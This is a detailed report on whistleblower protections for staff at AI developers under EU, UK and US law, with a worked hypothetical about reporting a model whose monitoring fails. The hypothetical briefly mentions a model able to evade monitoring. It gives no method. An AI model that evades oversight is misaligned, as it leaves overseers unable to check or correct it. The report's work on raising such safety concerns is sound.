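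### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

The Directive dates from 2019 and does not list artificial intelligence among the fields it covers. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, fills this gap by applying the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate protection against cyberattacks.

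The protection began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Before then, an employee who reported a breach of the Act had to fit it into one of the older fields, such as network security. The 2026 amendments to the Act do not appear to have changed Article 87, but they delayed some duties for high-risk AI systems, and an employee can't report a breach of a duty before it takes effect.

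A would face a more serious problem under the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The company could argue that its unreleased model is still in development. A might reply that staff already use the model for real work, or that the company will very likely release it with the same fault. These arguments could fail, and A would then have no infringement to report. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it explicitly covers risks from internal use.

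### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has an online tool for whistleblowers. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the tool is open to people professionally connected to a provider of such models, or of an AI system the Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the subjects the tool accepts, including prohibited uses of AI, transparency, high-risk systems and harmful practices that could affect health or safety.

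Whistleblowers can use the tool's secure inbox to follow their case and answer questions while staying anonymous. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it is competent to handle the matter. Feedback on any action should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An employee could easily confuse the tool with the European Commission's similarly named *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires people to identify themselves.

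The Office promises encryption and limited internal access to reports, but it can't stop a company from guessing who made the report once the Office asks about the test. A whistleblower who loses their anonymity this way keeps the Directive's protection if they met its conditions when they reported. But the Office can't give anyone their job back, so an employee who wants reinstatement has to go to a national court.

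### An employee in San Francisco

Suppose an employee of an AI developer in San Francisco discovers that a model the company sells in Europe breaks the AI Act. The Act applies to the company because it sells the model there, and the employee can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool because they work for the provider. But the employee probably has no European protection against dismissal. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people whose professional relationship with the company is "governed by EU law", and the employee's contract is almost certainly governed by California law.

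The Directive doesn't say that a whistleblower has to live or work in Europe, so a lawyer could try to argue that it covers anyone who reports a breach of EU law. However, the Directive works through national laws, and a French court would have little reason to hear a dispute between a California employer and a California employee. An engineer employed by the company's Paris office and temporarily working in San Francisco would have a much better case.

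American law may not provide the missing protection. California's general whistleblower statute doesn't cover breaches of foreign laws such as the AI Act. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to American officials, so it wouldn't clearly protect a technical report sent to Brussels. A would be safer if the facts also suggested a breach of SB 53 and A reported them to the California Attorney General first. If the facts didn't suggest such a breach, A would depend mostly on staying anonymous.

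### United Kingdom law

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Their staff can rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects workers from their first day in the job, according to HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and shows one of several types of wrongdoing. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and danger to anyone's health or safety. Because danger is a separate category, a worker who reports it doesn't need to identify a law that the company has broken. Breaches of another country's law also count, so a DeepMind researcher could report internally that Google was violating the AI Act or SB 53.

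A's report should easily pass the public interest test. Tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, which of their interests it harms, how serious it is and who is responsible, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026). The small chance of an accident is a bigger problem for A. The law covers danger that exists now or is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe is far below that. A could argue instead that the unmonitored model already endangers people, just as a car with faulty brakes is dangerous before it hits anyone. That seems the better interpretation, but a tribunal might not accept it for a model that has never hurt anybody.

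The UK government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* says that volunteers, non-executive directors and most self-employed people are unlikely to qualify for protection. An independent contractor hired to attack an AI model and find its weaknesses could therefore have a claim in France but not in the United Kingdom.

### Whom a UK employee can tell

Reporting to the employer is easiest, but an employee generally doesn't have to do so before reporting externally. External reports usually go to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on an official list. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) explains that a worker who reports to one must also reasonably believe that the information is "substantially true". A has seen the test results and could probably meet this standard, but B might not if B had only heard about them.

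The list has no specific body for technology companies, according to Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, which describes a review of the system. Public administration, health and finance accounted for 96% of the qualifying reports that prescribed persons received. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be on the list, although it is probably the British body best able to understand A's report.

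A whistleblower would have to find a listed regulator whose responsibilities cover the danger they want to report. The Information Commissioner deals with personal data, for example, and the Health and Safety Executive with risks that work activities create for the public. Neither was set up to judge whether a model can evade monitoring. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters that fall within another listed body's area.

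Reports to the AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, METR or a newspaper would have to meet the stricter conditions for other disclosures. The law protects reports to newspapers only in limited circumstances, according to Doyle Clayton's *Employment Law Guide 2026*. Usually the employee has to tell the employer or a regulator first, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable. In the UK, confidentiality agreements can't prevent a protected disclosure, but they may still bind an employee who reports to the wrong recipient.

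### What a tribunal can award

A dismissal is automatically unfair if a protected disclosure was the only or main reason for it. Compensation isn't subject to the usual cap, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). The lack of a cap matters a great deal to AI staff because of their equity. If A had a 25% chance of recovering all $3.25 million of lost shares, wages and costs, rather than $1 million, A's expected loss would fall from $1.28 million to $1.055 million. But the company would probably dispute how many of the shares A would have stayed long enough to earn.

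An employee can also apply for interim relief within seven days of the dismissal. If the tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the company to keep paying the employee until the final hearing. A would receive about $29,000 a month before tax. Seven days is very little time to find a lawyer and assemble the evidence, so A would need to prepare before reporting. The deadline for the main claim rose from three months to six for dismissals on or after 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

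Official statistics have generally put the share of whistleblowing claims that succeed at a hearing in the low single digits. Most claimants settle or withdraw before a hearing, and a settlement, even a large one, counts as neither a win nor a loss. The figure therefore doesn't measure an employee's chance of recovering money, though it does suggest that a public ruling in the employee's favour is unlikely.

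The number of claims has also grown sharply, which could lengthen waits for a hearing. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, says it is unclear whether the cause is better reporting channels, worse management or AI tools that help people write complaints faster.

### Reform proposals in 2026

In October 2026 the UK government began consulting on whistleblowing law, including whether the listed types of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks. An explicit category for serious AI dangers could settle whether an accident has to be "likely". The government may also drop the "substantially true" condition for reports to regulators, protect some self-employed people and extend the time limit for requesting interim relief from 7 to 14 days.

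Employers with 50 or more staff might also have to maintain a reporting procedure and follow up on disclosures. Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) points out that this would bring the UK closer to the EU but might change little, because most large and medium-sized companies already have such procedures. Adding a body with AI expertise to the official list would probably help A more.

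The UK government's consultation on whistleblowing reform doesn't help an employee who has to decide now whether to report. It closes on 8 January 2027, and the government expects to respond later that year, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). Members of Parliament or peers introduced bills for an independent whistleblowing body in 2020, 2021 and 2024, but the UK still doesn't have one.

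### If A and B worked in Paris or London

France's Sapin II law would help A more than the Directive alone. It covers threats to the general interest as well as breaches of law, if the person reports in good faith and without direct payment. In Paris, A could therefore report the failed monitoring even if the AI Act didn't apply to an unreleased model. A French court can also order the company to advance money for legal costs, and for living expenses if the whistleblower's finances have seriously worsened. This could help A, who has little cash.

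The table assumes that the company has broken no law, and that each employee has a local contract and reasonable grounds for the report.

| | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| A tells the board | Protected as a warning of a threat to the public | Protected if the tribunal accepts that the danger exists or is likely |
| A tells a public authority | Protected if the authority is competent | Protected if a listed body covers the danger |
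| B tells the senior manager | Protected on the same basis as A | Protected on the same basis as A |
| Reason for a dismissal | The company has to justify it | The report has to be the main reason |

The difference is greatest for B. In Paris or London, B could warn a senior manager about a danger that broke no law and have a reasonable claim if the company retaliated, whether or not the company had a government contract. But B might lose their visa before winning the claim.

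## Choosing where to report

Most whistleblower laws protect only reports to particular recipients, so Employee A's choice affects both A's legal position and the chance that anyone fixes the monitoring. The recipients below are listed roughly from least to most exposure. An outside lawyer is the safest person to talk to but can't do anything about the model.

### A lawyer and other outside advice

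A lawyer can explain which laws apply before A has given anyone a reason to retaliate, and normally has to keep the conversation confidential. The company's lawyers don't owe A that confidentiality, because the company is their client. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group quoted in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), warns that company lawyers don't have to pass a complaint on to the government. It advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department.

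Psst, a nonprofit, gives free legal advice to concerned technology workers. Astral Codex Ten suggests contacting it through Signal on a personal device and says a lawyer answers the messages. AIWI offers grants for whistleblowers' defence and connects employees with lawyers who work for free. But a free lawyer may have little time, and B shouldn't rely on a grant until AIWI has approved it.

AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service through which employees can anonymously ask independent technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. A could ask whether a certain kind of monitoring is known to fail. The expert couldn't check A's test results, though, so the answer might not settle whether A's model is dangerous.

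### The company's own channel

An internal report can reach someone with the power to switch the model off that day. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer major lawsuits. Reporting may have prevented some of these fines and lawsuits, but the pattern may also arise because well-run firms both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

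Reporting internally also reveals the employee to the people best placed to punish them. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first reported internally, as had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. These figures describe different groups of people, but if the groups were comparable, retaliation would be about six times as common among those who reported internally first. Much of that gap probably exists because companies can't punish secret reports they never hear about, rather than because managers particularly dislike internal complaints.

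Talking informally to the person in charge may achieve little. Daniel Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he suggested to Sam Altman that OpenAI put more resources into safety. He said that Altman seemed to agree, but that very little changed (Sherry, *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*).

### OpenAI's policy

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, staff could report to a manager, HR, the legal team or the anonymous Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that these channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the whistleblower.

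OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, puts the Compliance team in charge of the line but still has Legal and Security help handle reports of violations. This arrangement reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's security staff also questioned the three safety researchers before their dismissal in October. An employee may reasonably hesitate to confide in a department that also investigates leaks.

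OpenAI's policy treats reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it.

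A safety review could end quickly in a case like A's. The people in charge already know that the monitoring fails and have chosen to keep using the model, so Compliance might conclude that the right people have made the decision. Compliance could pass the concern to senior leadership or the board's safety committee but doesn't have to. Intentional breaches of OpenAI's safety policies count as misconduct, so an employee with evidence of one should report it as misconduct and name the rule that was broken.

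OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish someone gradually would probably describe the punishment that way. The policy also treats leaking to the media, using unapproved communication channels and taking documents out of the company's systems as misconduct, though it makes an exception for taking documents when the law protects the employee.

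AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It still found no way to appeal, no clear independence from executives, and no sign that employees could enforce the promise against retaliation beyond what the law already provides. It also noted that the policy doesn't mention the monthly updates to whistleblowers or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI must provide these anyway, but staff who read only the policy won't know to ask for them.

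### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. The officer should understand a technical report, but is also responsible for the framework that the company may have broken.

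A channel for reporting breaches of a company's framework becomes less useful if the company weakens the framework, because employees can't report breaches of commitments it has withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic says its staff can raise other problems in a general forum and that it has an emergency system for harmful uses of its services.

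Google publishes a general code of conduct but not its other whistleblowing policies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind answered that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives a final outcome within 90 days, and lets staff go to regulators if it misses a deadline. xAI answered that its unpublished policy covers violations of law, that its compliance or legal department oversees reports, and that it sets no deadlines. The policy may therefore not cover an xAI engineer's concern about a danger that breaks no law.

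Meta has not published a full policy either. The Future of Life Institute rated its policy reasonably well in 2026 but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. When Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet whether they would publish their policies, neither replied.

### Scores and missing results

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten.

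| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions for AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The score differences between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are too small to matter to an employee. All five companies scored poorly on investigations, which should worry A more than a low score for channels would, because A can find a way to send a report but has little assurance that someone independent will look into it.

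These scores predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's new deadlines. The Institute also gave points for written provisions, some of which only the company's own staff can read. Google got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days despite its survey answer, so the Institute evidently didn't take every answer at face value. In the Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators behind those grades concern whistleblowing.

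The most useful evidence about a channel would be its results, such as how many people used it and how many of them still work at the company a year later. No major AI developer is known to publish these figures regularly. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has committed to monitoring how well staff comply with its policy, but not to publishing what it finds.

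AIWI and Coventry University have been surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what stops them from speaking up. AIWI plans a report, but the results and sample size don't appear to be public yet. In AIWI's earlier interviews, many insiders didn't know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One former insider said managers would automatically learn that someone had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI didn't say how many people it interviewed, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

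### The board

Directors are among the few people inside a company who can overrule its executives. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. If the concern is about the managers using the model, the employee needs to reach someone above them.

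A report to the board offers little secrecy. Directors depend on managers for most of what they know about the models, and they will probably ask the general counsel or the chief executive about the report. Even if the directors withhold A's name, A's knowledge of the test may identify A. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave a security memo to OpenAI board members, says the company gave him a formal warning for it.

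An employee should write to directors by name instead of waiting for the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, and should copy the general counsel for legal protection.

### California's Attorney General and other regulators

Employees can report to the California Attorney General through a whistleblower hotline without telling the company first. OpenAI links to the hotline in its policy and accepts that staff may use it to report breaches of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Unlike a journalist, the Attorney General can investigate and sue, as his office did over the Hugging Face attack.

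There are no public figures on how many AI employees have used this route, and the first annual report isn't due until 2027. It is also not publicly known whether an employee's report contributed to the lawsuit.

The Attorney General can keep A's name confidential, but his questions about one particular test could still reveal A's identity. If the company has broken no law, he may be unable to make it stop using the model. If the danger is to European users, the EU's AI Office has more expertise, but reporting to it leaves A with weaker protection in California.

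Some government programmes give employees a financial reason to skip the internal channel. The US Justice Department pays some whistleblowers part of the money it recovers, but only for information it doesn't already have. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written for companies by the law firm Debevoise, warns that this makes employees more likely to go to the department first. The payments are for reports of criminal misconduct, so they would rarely apply to a monitoring failure that breaks no law.

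### Legislators

A member of Congress can question executives in public, propose a law, or ask a regulator to look into a report. These steps can pressure a company much faster than an investigation would. But the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about the October dismissals could only make requests. Constantin reported that they also wanted the company to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight exists.

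If A reports to a legislator, A's confidentiality depends mostly on the discretion of the legislator and a few staff. They may also care more about holding a hearing than about repairing the monitoring. A should approach the legislator through a lawyer, and ideally choose one whose committee can issue subpoenas.

### Outside safety groups

METR or Redwood Research could probably understand A's test results faster than any government office. Neither organization can order the company to do anything, and an employee who talks to them without permission may lose their job, as the dispute over OpenAI's contact with METR showed.

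This route is safer if the company hires outside reviewers and lets them interview staff, because A can then answer their questions with permission. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue that employees may tell reviewers about problems they never shared with senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves. A should first ask for the written scope of the interview, because permission to discuss the safety framework may not cover an unreleased model's design.

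### The press

Press coverage can quickly lead a company to change a policy, as it did when OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' vested equity. It works best when the public can understand the problem without seeing confidential records. A journalist can't inspect a company's model or fix its monitoring, and the company may respond to publication by looking for the source instead of fixing the problem.

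A careful journalist will protect A's name but can't remove the evidence A has left at work. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that someone agonising over whether to leak a document rereads it. Many whistleblowers also complain internally before they leak, which lets the company connect the complaint to the leak. If A tries the proper channels first, A probably can't expect to stay anonymous when the newspaper publishes the story.

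### Acting together

A company can dismiss one critic much more easily than several hundred. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 frontier-lab employees signed the July 2026 letter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) describes staff winning an internal dispute. The article drew on internal Slack messages, so what employees write to colleagues may not stay inside the company.

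An open letter suits a general demand, such as slower development or protection for whistleblowers. It is a poor way to report a specific failure, because signatories would have to publish confidential facts. A and B could instead ask colleagues to support a rule that nobody may use a model internally until its monitoring passes a test.

Some employees want more permanent groups. The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting interested workers in November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suggests groups at rival companies could jointly refuse to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor, though he admits some such agreements might be close to illegal.

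The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when two or more act together over pay or working conditions, even without a formal union. The company may not dismiss them for discussing a shared complaint or presenting it to managers. An employee dismissed for this has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order reinstatement and back pay.

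The Act gives employees much less protection when they report danger to the public. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the Board held that the Act did not protect nursing-home employees who called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were worried about patients rather than their own working conditions. An AI company could make the same argument about A and B.

Alexander notes that many safety demands are also about work, including the staffing of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. A and B could object to certifying a system they know is broken, or ask for enough staff to repair it. Either demand, if sincere, would give them a better claim to legal protection than a letter about human extinction. Alexander thinks researchers could strike over safety even without legal protection, but that would be reckless for just two employees, one of them on a visa.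 The Act also excludes supervisors, which could exclude A if A manages other engineers.

### Keeping records

A and B should start keeping dated notes before they report anything, recording who said what, when, and who else was present. A short note such as "4 January, 3 p.m.: told my manager about the monitoring result; she said no change before March" is stronger evidence than a long account written from memory after a dismissal.

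The notes should leave out technical details, because the company may own them or treat them as confidential. A can record a document's title and location instead of its contents, so that an investigator or a court can request the document later. Raising the concern by work email creates another record, which the company may have to produce in a lawsuit. A shouldn't raise it through disappearing messages, since they would destroy A's own evidence.

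Neither employee should copy, photograph or forward company files without legal advice, even if the files would prove the case. They also shouldn't search through records they don't need for work, because the search itself could give the company a reason to dismiss them, as Margaret Mitchell's case at Google suggests.

Both should, however, keep their personal papers: employment contracts, equity agreements, pay records and any notice of their rights under SB 53. If a document is marked confidential, they should check with the lawyer first. Past appraisals are also worth keeping, because they can show whether criticism of A's work began only after the report.

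### A sequence for A and for B

| Stage | Employee A | Employee B |
|---|---|---|
| First week | See a whistleblower lawyer | Get free legal advice and pay for an hour with an immigration lawyer |
| Second week | Send a signed report to the board and the general counsel | Tell A what B has seen |
| Two weeks after A's report is due | Report to the Attorney General and the relevant federal inspector general | If A hasn't reported, use the anonymous internal line |
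| If the company still does nothing | Approach a member of Congress through the lawyer | Report anonymously to the Attorney General if the company has broken its safety framework |
| Last resort | Consider the press, with legal advice | Leave the press to A |

A should sign because the report is more likely to work if a named engineer can answer the board's questions and explain how to fix the problem. A helped build the monitoring and would be an obvious suspect anyway. With the earlier placeholders, signing raises the chance of identification from 80% to 100% and A's expected loss from $1.28 million to $1.6 million. A signature makes it easier to prove in court that the company knew who reported, but A's chance of recovering $1 million would have to rise from 25% to almost 90% to offset the added loss.

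Two weeks is enough for a company that already knows about the failure. If the model could cause serious harm within days, or if A sees someone deleting test records, A should report to the board and the Attorney General on the same day. Writing to both the Attorney General and the inspector general gives A the best chance of protection under state law and the federal contractor statutes.

B should stay unnamed for as long as possible. A court might eventually give B money or even the job back, but B could have to leave the country 60 days after dismissal. If anonymity cut the chance of identification to 40%, B's chance of dismissal would fall from 10–50% to 4–20%. With an even chance of finding a new sponsor, B's risk of having to leave would fall from 5–25% to 2–10%. This assumes that managers who identified B would be no more likely to dismiss B for having tried to stay anonymous.

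Reporting anonymously would make retaliation harder for B to prove, because B would first have to show that the company guessed who made the report. Telling only A may not count as a protected report. B should accept the weaker claim, because A has the standing and the savings to report openly. But if A backs out, B shouldn't raise the failure in a meeting and then use the anonymous line, because everyone at the meeting would know whom to suspect. B should write from a personal device, away from the company's network, and leave out anything only B could know.

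## Suing for retaliation and applying for rewards

If the company dismisses Employee A after a report, A may have as little as six months to make a legal claim and could then wait years for any money. A reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is a separate payment for the information A provides, so A could apply for one even if nobody retaliated.

### Deadlines and the agency stage

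| Claim | Where it starts | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, for staff of listed companies | The Labor Department | 180 days |
| Federal contractor statutes | The inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract | 3 years |
| California section 1102.5 | A court or the state Labor Commissioner | 3 years in court, 1 year with the Commissioner |
| SB 53 | A court | Probably 3 years |
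| Dodd-Frank | A federal court | 6 years |

The time to file usually runs from the day the company announces the dismissal, not from the last day of work. If Employee B negotiated two months of paid notice to help with the visa, those months would count as part of that time.

An employee files a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). An investigator asks both sides for their accounts and can order the company to take the employee back while the case continues. Either side can then ask for a hearing before one of the department's judges. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can start again in federal court.

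Under the contractor statutes, the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the employee can sue if the agency has not ordered a remedy after 210 days. A could take the California claims to court without going to an agency first, or to an arbitrator if A has signed an arbitration clause that covers them. Each side then has to hand over relevant documents, so A can see for the first time what the managers wrote to one another about A's report.

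### What each side has to prove

Most modern whistleblower laws divide the burden of proof as SB 53 does. The employee has to show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer then has to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence, which is a much higher standard.

Wallen Lawson, who looked after PPG's paint in hardware stores, brought the leading California case. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the store would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to an anonymous ethics hotline. PPG stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of evaluating Lawson, and some months later it fired him, citing poor performance.

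A federal judge ruled against Lawson because he couldn't show that poor performance, PPG's stated reason for dismissing him, was a pretext. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test, holding that an employee can win even if legitimate reasons also contributed to the dismissal (Kruger, 2022, *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*). The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

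This helps employees whose employer has a genuine complaint about them. Suppose A opened a restricted file without permission, and the company dismissed A for it two weeks after A's report. A doesn't have to prove that the company made up the complaint. If 20 colleagues had done the same and kept their jobs, the company would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed A anyway.

Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason. The rule covers reports of lawbreaking, but it is unclear whether it covers reports of dangers that break no law, which SB 53 protects separately. An employer can also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days have passed, and employers seldom dismiss whistleblowers immediately anyway.

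In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley has to show that the employer treated them worse because of the report, but not that the employer was hostile. To avoid liability, the employer then has to show that it would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing.

Courts still disagree about how small a contribution counts. Ten federal appeals courts have described a contributing factor as anything that "tends to affect in any way" the decision, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by Anand, Karlan and colleagues (2025). They are Murray's lawyers, but the opinion they were appealing, the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), cites cases from the same ten courts. That opinion requires the report to have actually helped cause the dismissal. The judges gave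 the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower. The report has affected how the company handled the dismissal, but it may have had no part in the decision.

The Second Circuit covers New York, but California's Supreme Court quoted the broader wording with apparent approval, so an employee in San Francisco probably has an easier test to meet than one in New York. The contractor statutes set an even easier test. They use the rules for federal employees, under which it can be enough that the managers knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. B, who may have no other protection, would benefit most.

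### Fourteen years of Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor, who had recently given him an excellent review, then recommended removing him. UBS fired Murray in February 2012, citing financial reasons.

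| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | Murray complains to the Labor Department, which takes no action |
| February 2014 | He sues in federal court |
| December 2017 | A jury decides in his favour |
| December 2020 | The judge enters the final judgment |
| August 2022 | The Second Circuit cancels the verdict because the jury wasn't told to look for retaliatory intent |
| February 2024 | The Supreme Court reverses the Second Circuit |
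| February 2025 | The Second Circuit cancels the verdict again, over the words "tended to affect in any way" |
| November 2025 | The Supreme Court declines to hear the case a second time |
| February 2026 | The trial judge orders a full retrial |
| March 2026 | Murray and UBS settle |

Murray had asked for $3 million, and by the time of the trial he was working an hourly job at a grocery, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022). In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, Failla (2020) awarded him $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, plus interest at 3.57% a year. The judge awarded nothing for future earnings and refused to reinstate him.

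UBS also had to pay $1.77 million for Murray's lawyers and their expenses, almost twice the damages. This was half of what the lawyers had asked for, according to *UBS Whistleblower Nabs $1.8M In Atty Fees On $1M Jury Win* (Queen, 2020). The 2025 ruling cancelled both the damages and the fees (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The second cancellation seems harsh. The jury had also found that UBS failed to prove it would have fired Murray anyway, and his lawyers say UBS never challenged that finding. The dissenting judge, Myrna Pérez, doubted that any reasonable juror would have misunderstood the instruction as badly as her colleagues feared. But UBS had objected to the wording before the jury began deliberating, so it could raise the point on appeal.

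Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) reported the settlement on 12 March. The terms don't appear to be public, so Murray may have received more than the jury awarded, or much less. Few cases take 14 years, but a long wait isn't unusual for those that reach a jury. *Sharkey v. J.P. Morgan Chase*, another Sarbanes-Oxley case, had been going for nearly nine years when Judge Cote ruled on a 2017 verdict of $563,000 in back pay and another $563,000 for distress. News outlets reported that she threw the verdict out.

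### The odds

Complaints to the Labor Department rarely end in a formal finding for the employee. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% before the department's judges. In the year to October 2009, investigators found merit in 2% of cases under three whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, while employees withdrew or lost 77%, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. About 80% of the investigations in the inspector general's audit skipped at least one essential step, so a dismissal did not always mean the complaint lacked merit.

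Most of the remaining fifth were presumably settlements, which are a more realistic goal than a ruling in the employee's favor. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* shows this pattern for aviation workers, whose whistleblower law is the source of the burdens of proof in Sarbanes-Oxley cases. Of 118 decisions in fiscal 2016, eight found merit and 28 were settlements, so 31% of the employees got something. OSHA dismissed 63 complaints, and employees withdrew the other 19.

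The placeholder used so far, a 25% chance that A recovers money, is therefore about right if it counts settlements and awards of any size. It is probably too high for a recovery of $1 million, because a company will usually pay much less than that to end a weak claim early.

Few people use the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure. OSHA completed 785 such cases in the six years to 2023, and the yearly number fell from 163 to 114. According to JD Supra, the Labor Department has proposed to keep 76 of OSHA's whistleblower staff, about two thirds of the total, for workplace-safety complaints. That would leave fewer than 40 for all the other laws OSHA now handles, from Sarbanes-Oxley to railway safety.

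California publishes no comparable success rate for lawsuits under section 1102.5, and SB 53 is too new to have one.

### What a court can award

Reinstatement restores the employee's salary and vesting schedule, but after several years the team may no longer exist, and perhaps neither side wants the employee to return. Back pay covers wages lost up to the judgment, minus what the employee earned elsewhere or could reasonably have earned. A skilled engineer who finds a job after six months may therefore be able to claim only $175,000 in lost salary. A court can also award future pay, compensation for distress, interest and legal fees.

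Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't allow punitive damages. California law sometimes does, if the employee also brings a claim for dismissal in violation of public policy. Sanford Wadler, the general counsel of the laboratory company Bio-Rad, lost his job in 2013 after telling its directors that he suspected bribery in China. A jury awarded him nearly $3 million in lost pay and $5 million in punitive damages. In 2019 an appeals court cancelled his double back pay under Dodd-Frank because he hadn't reported to the SEC. It also cancelled the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that provisions of a US anti-bribery statute counted as SEC rules. But it upheld the verdict on his California claim, including almost $8 million in damages.

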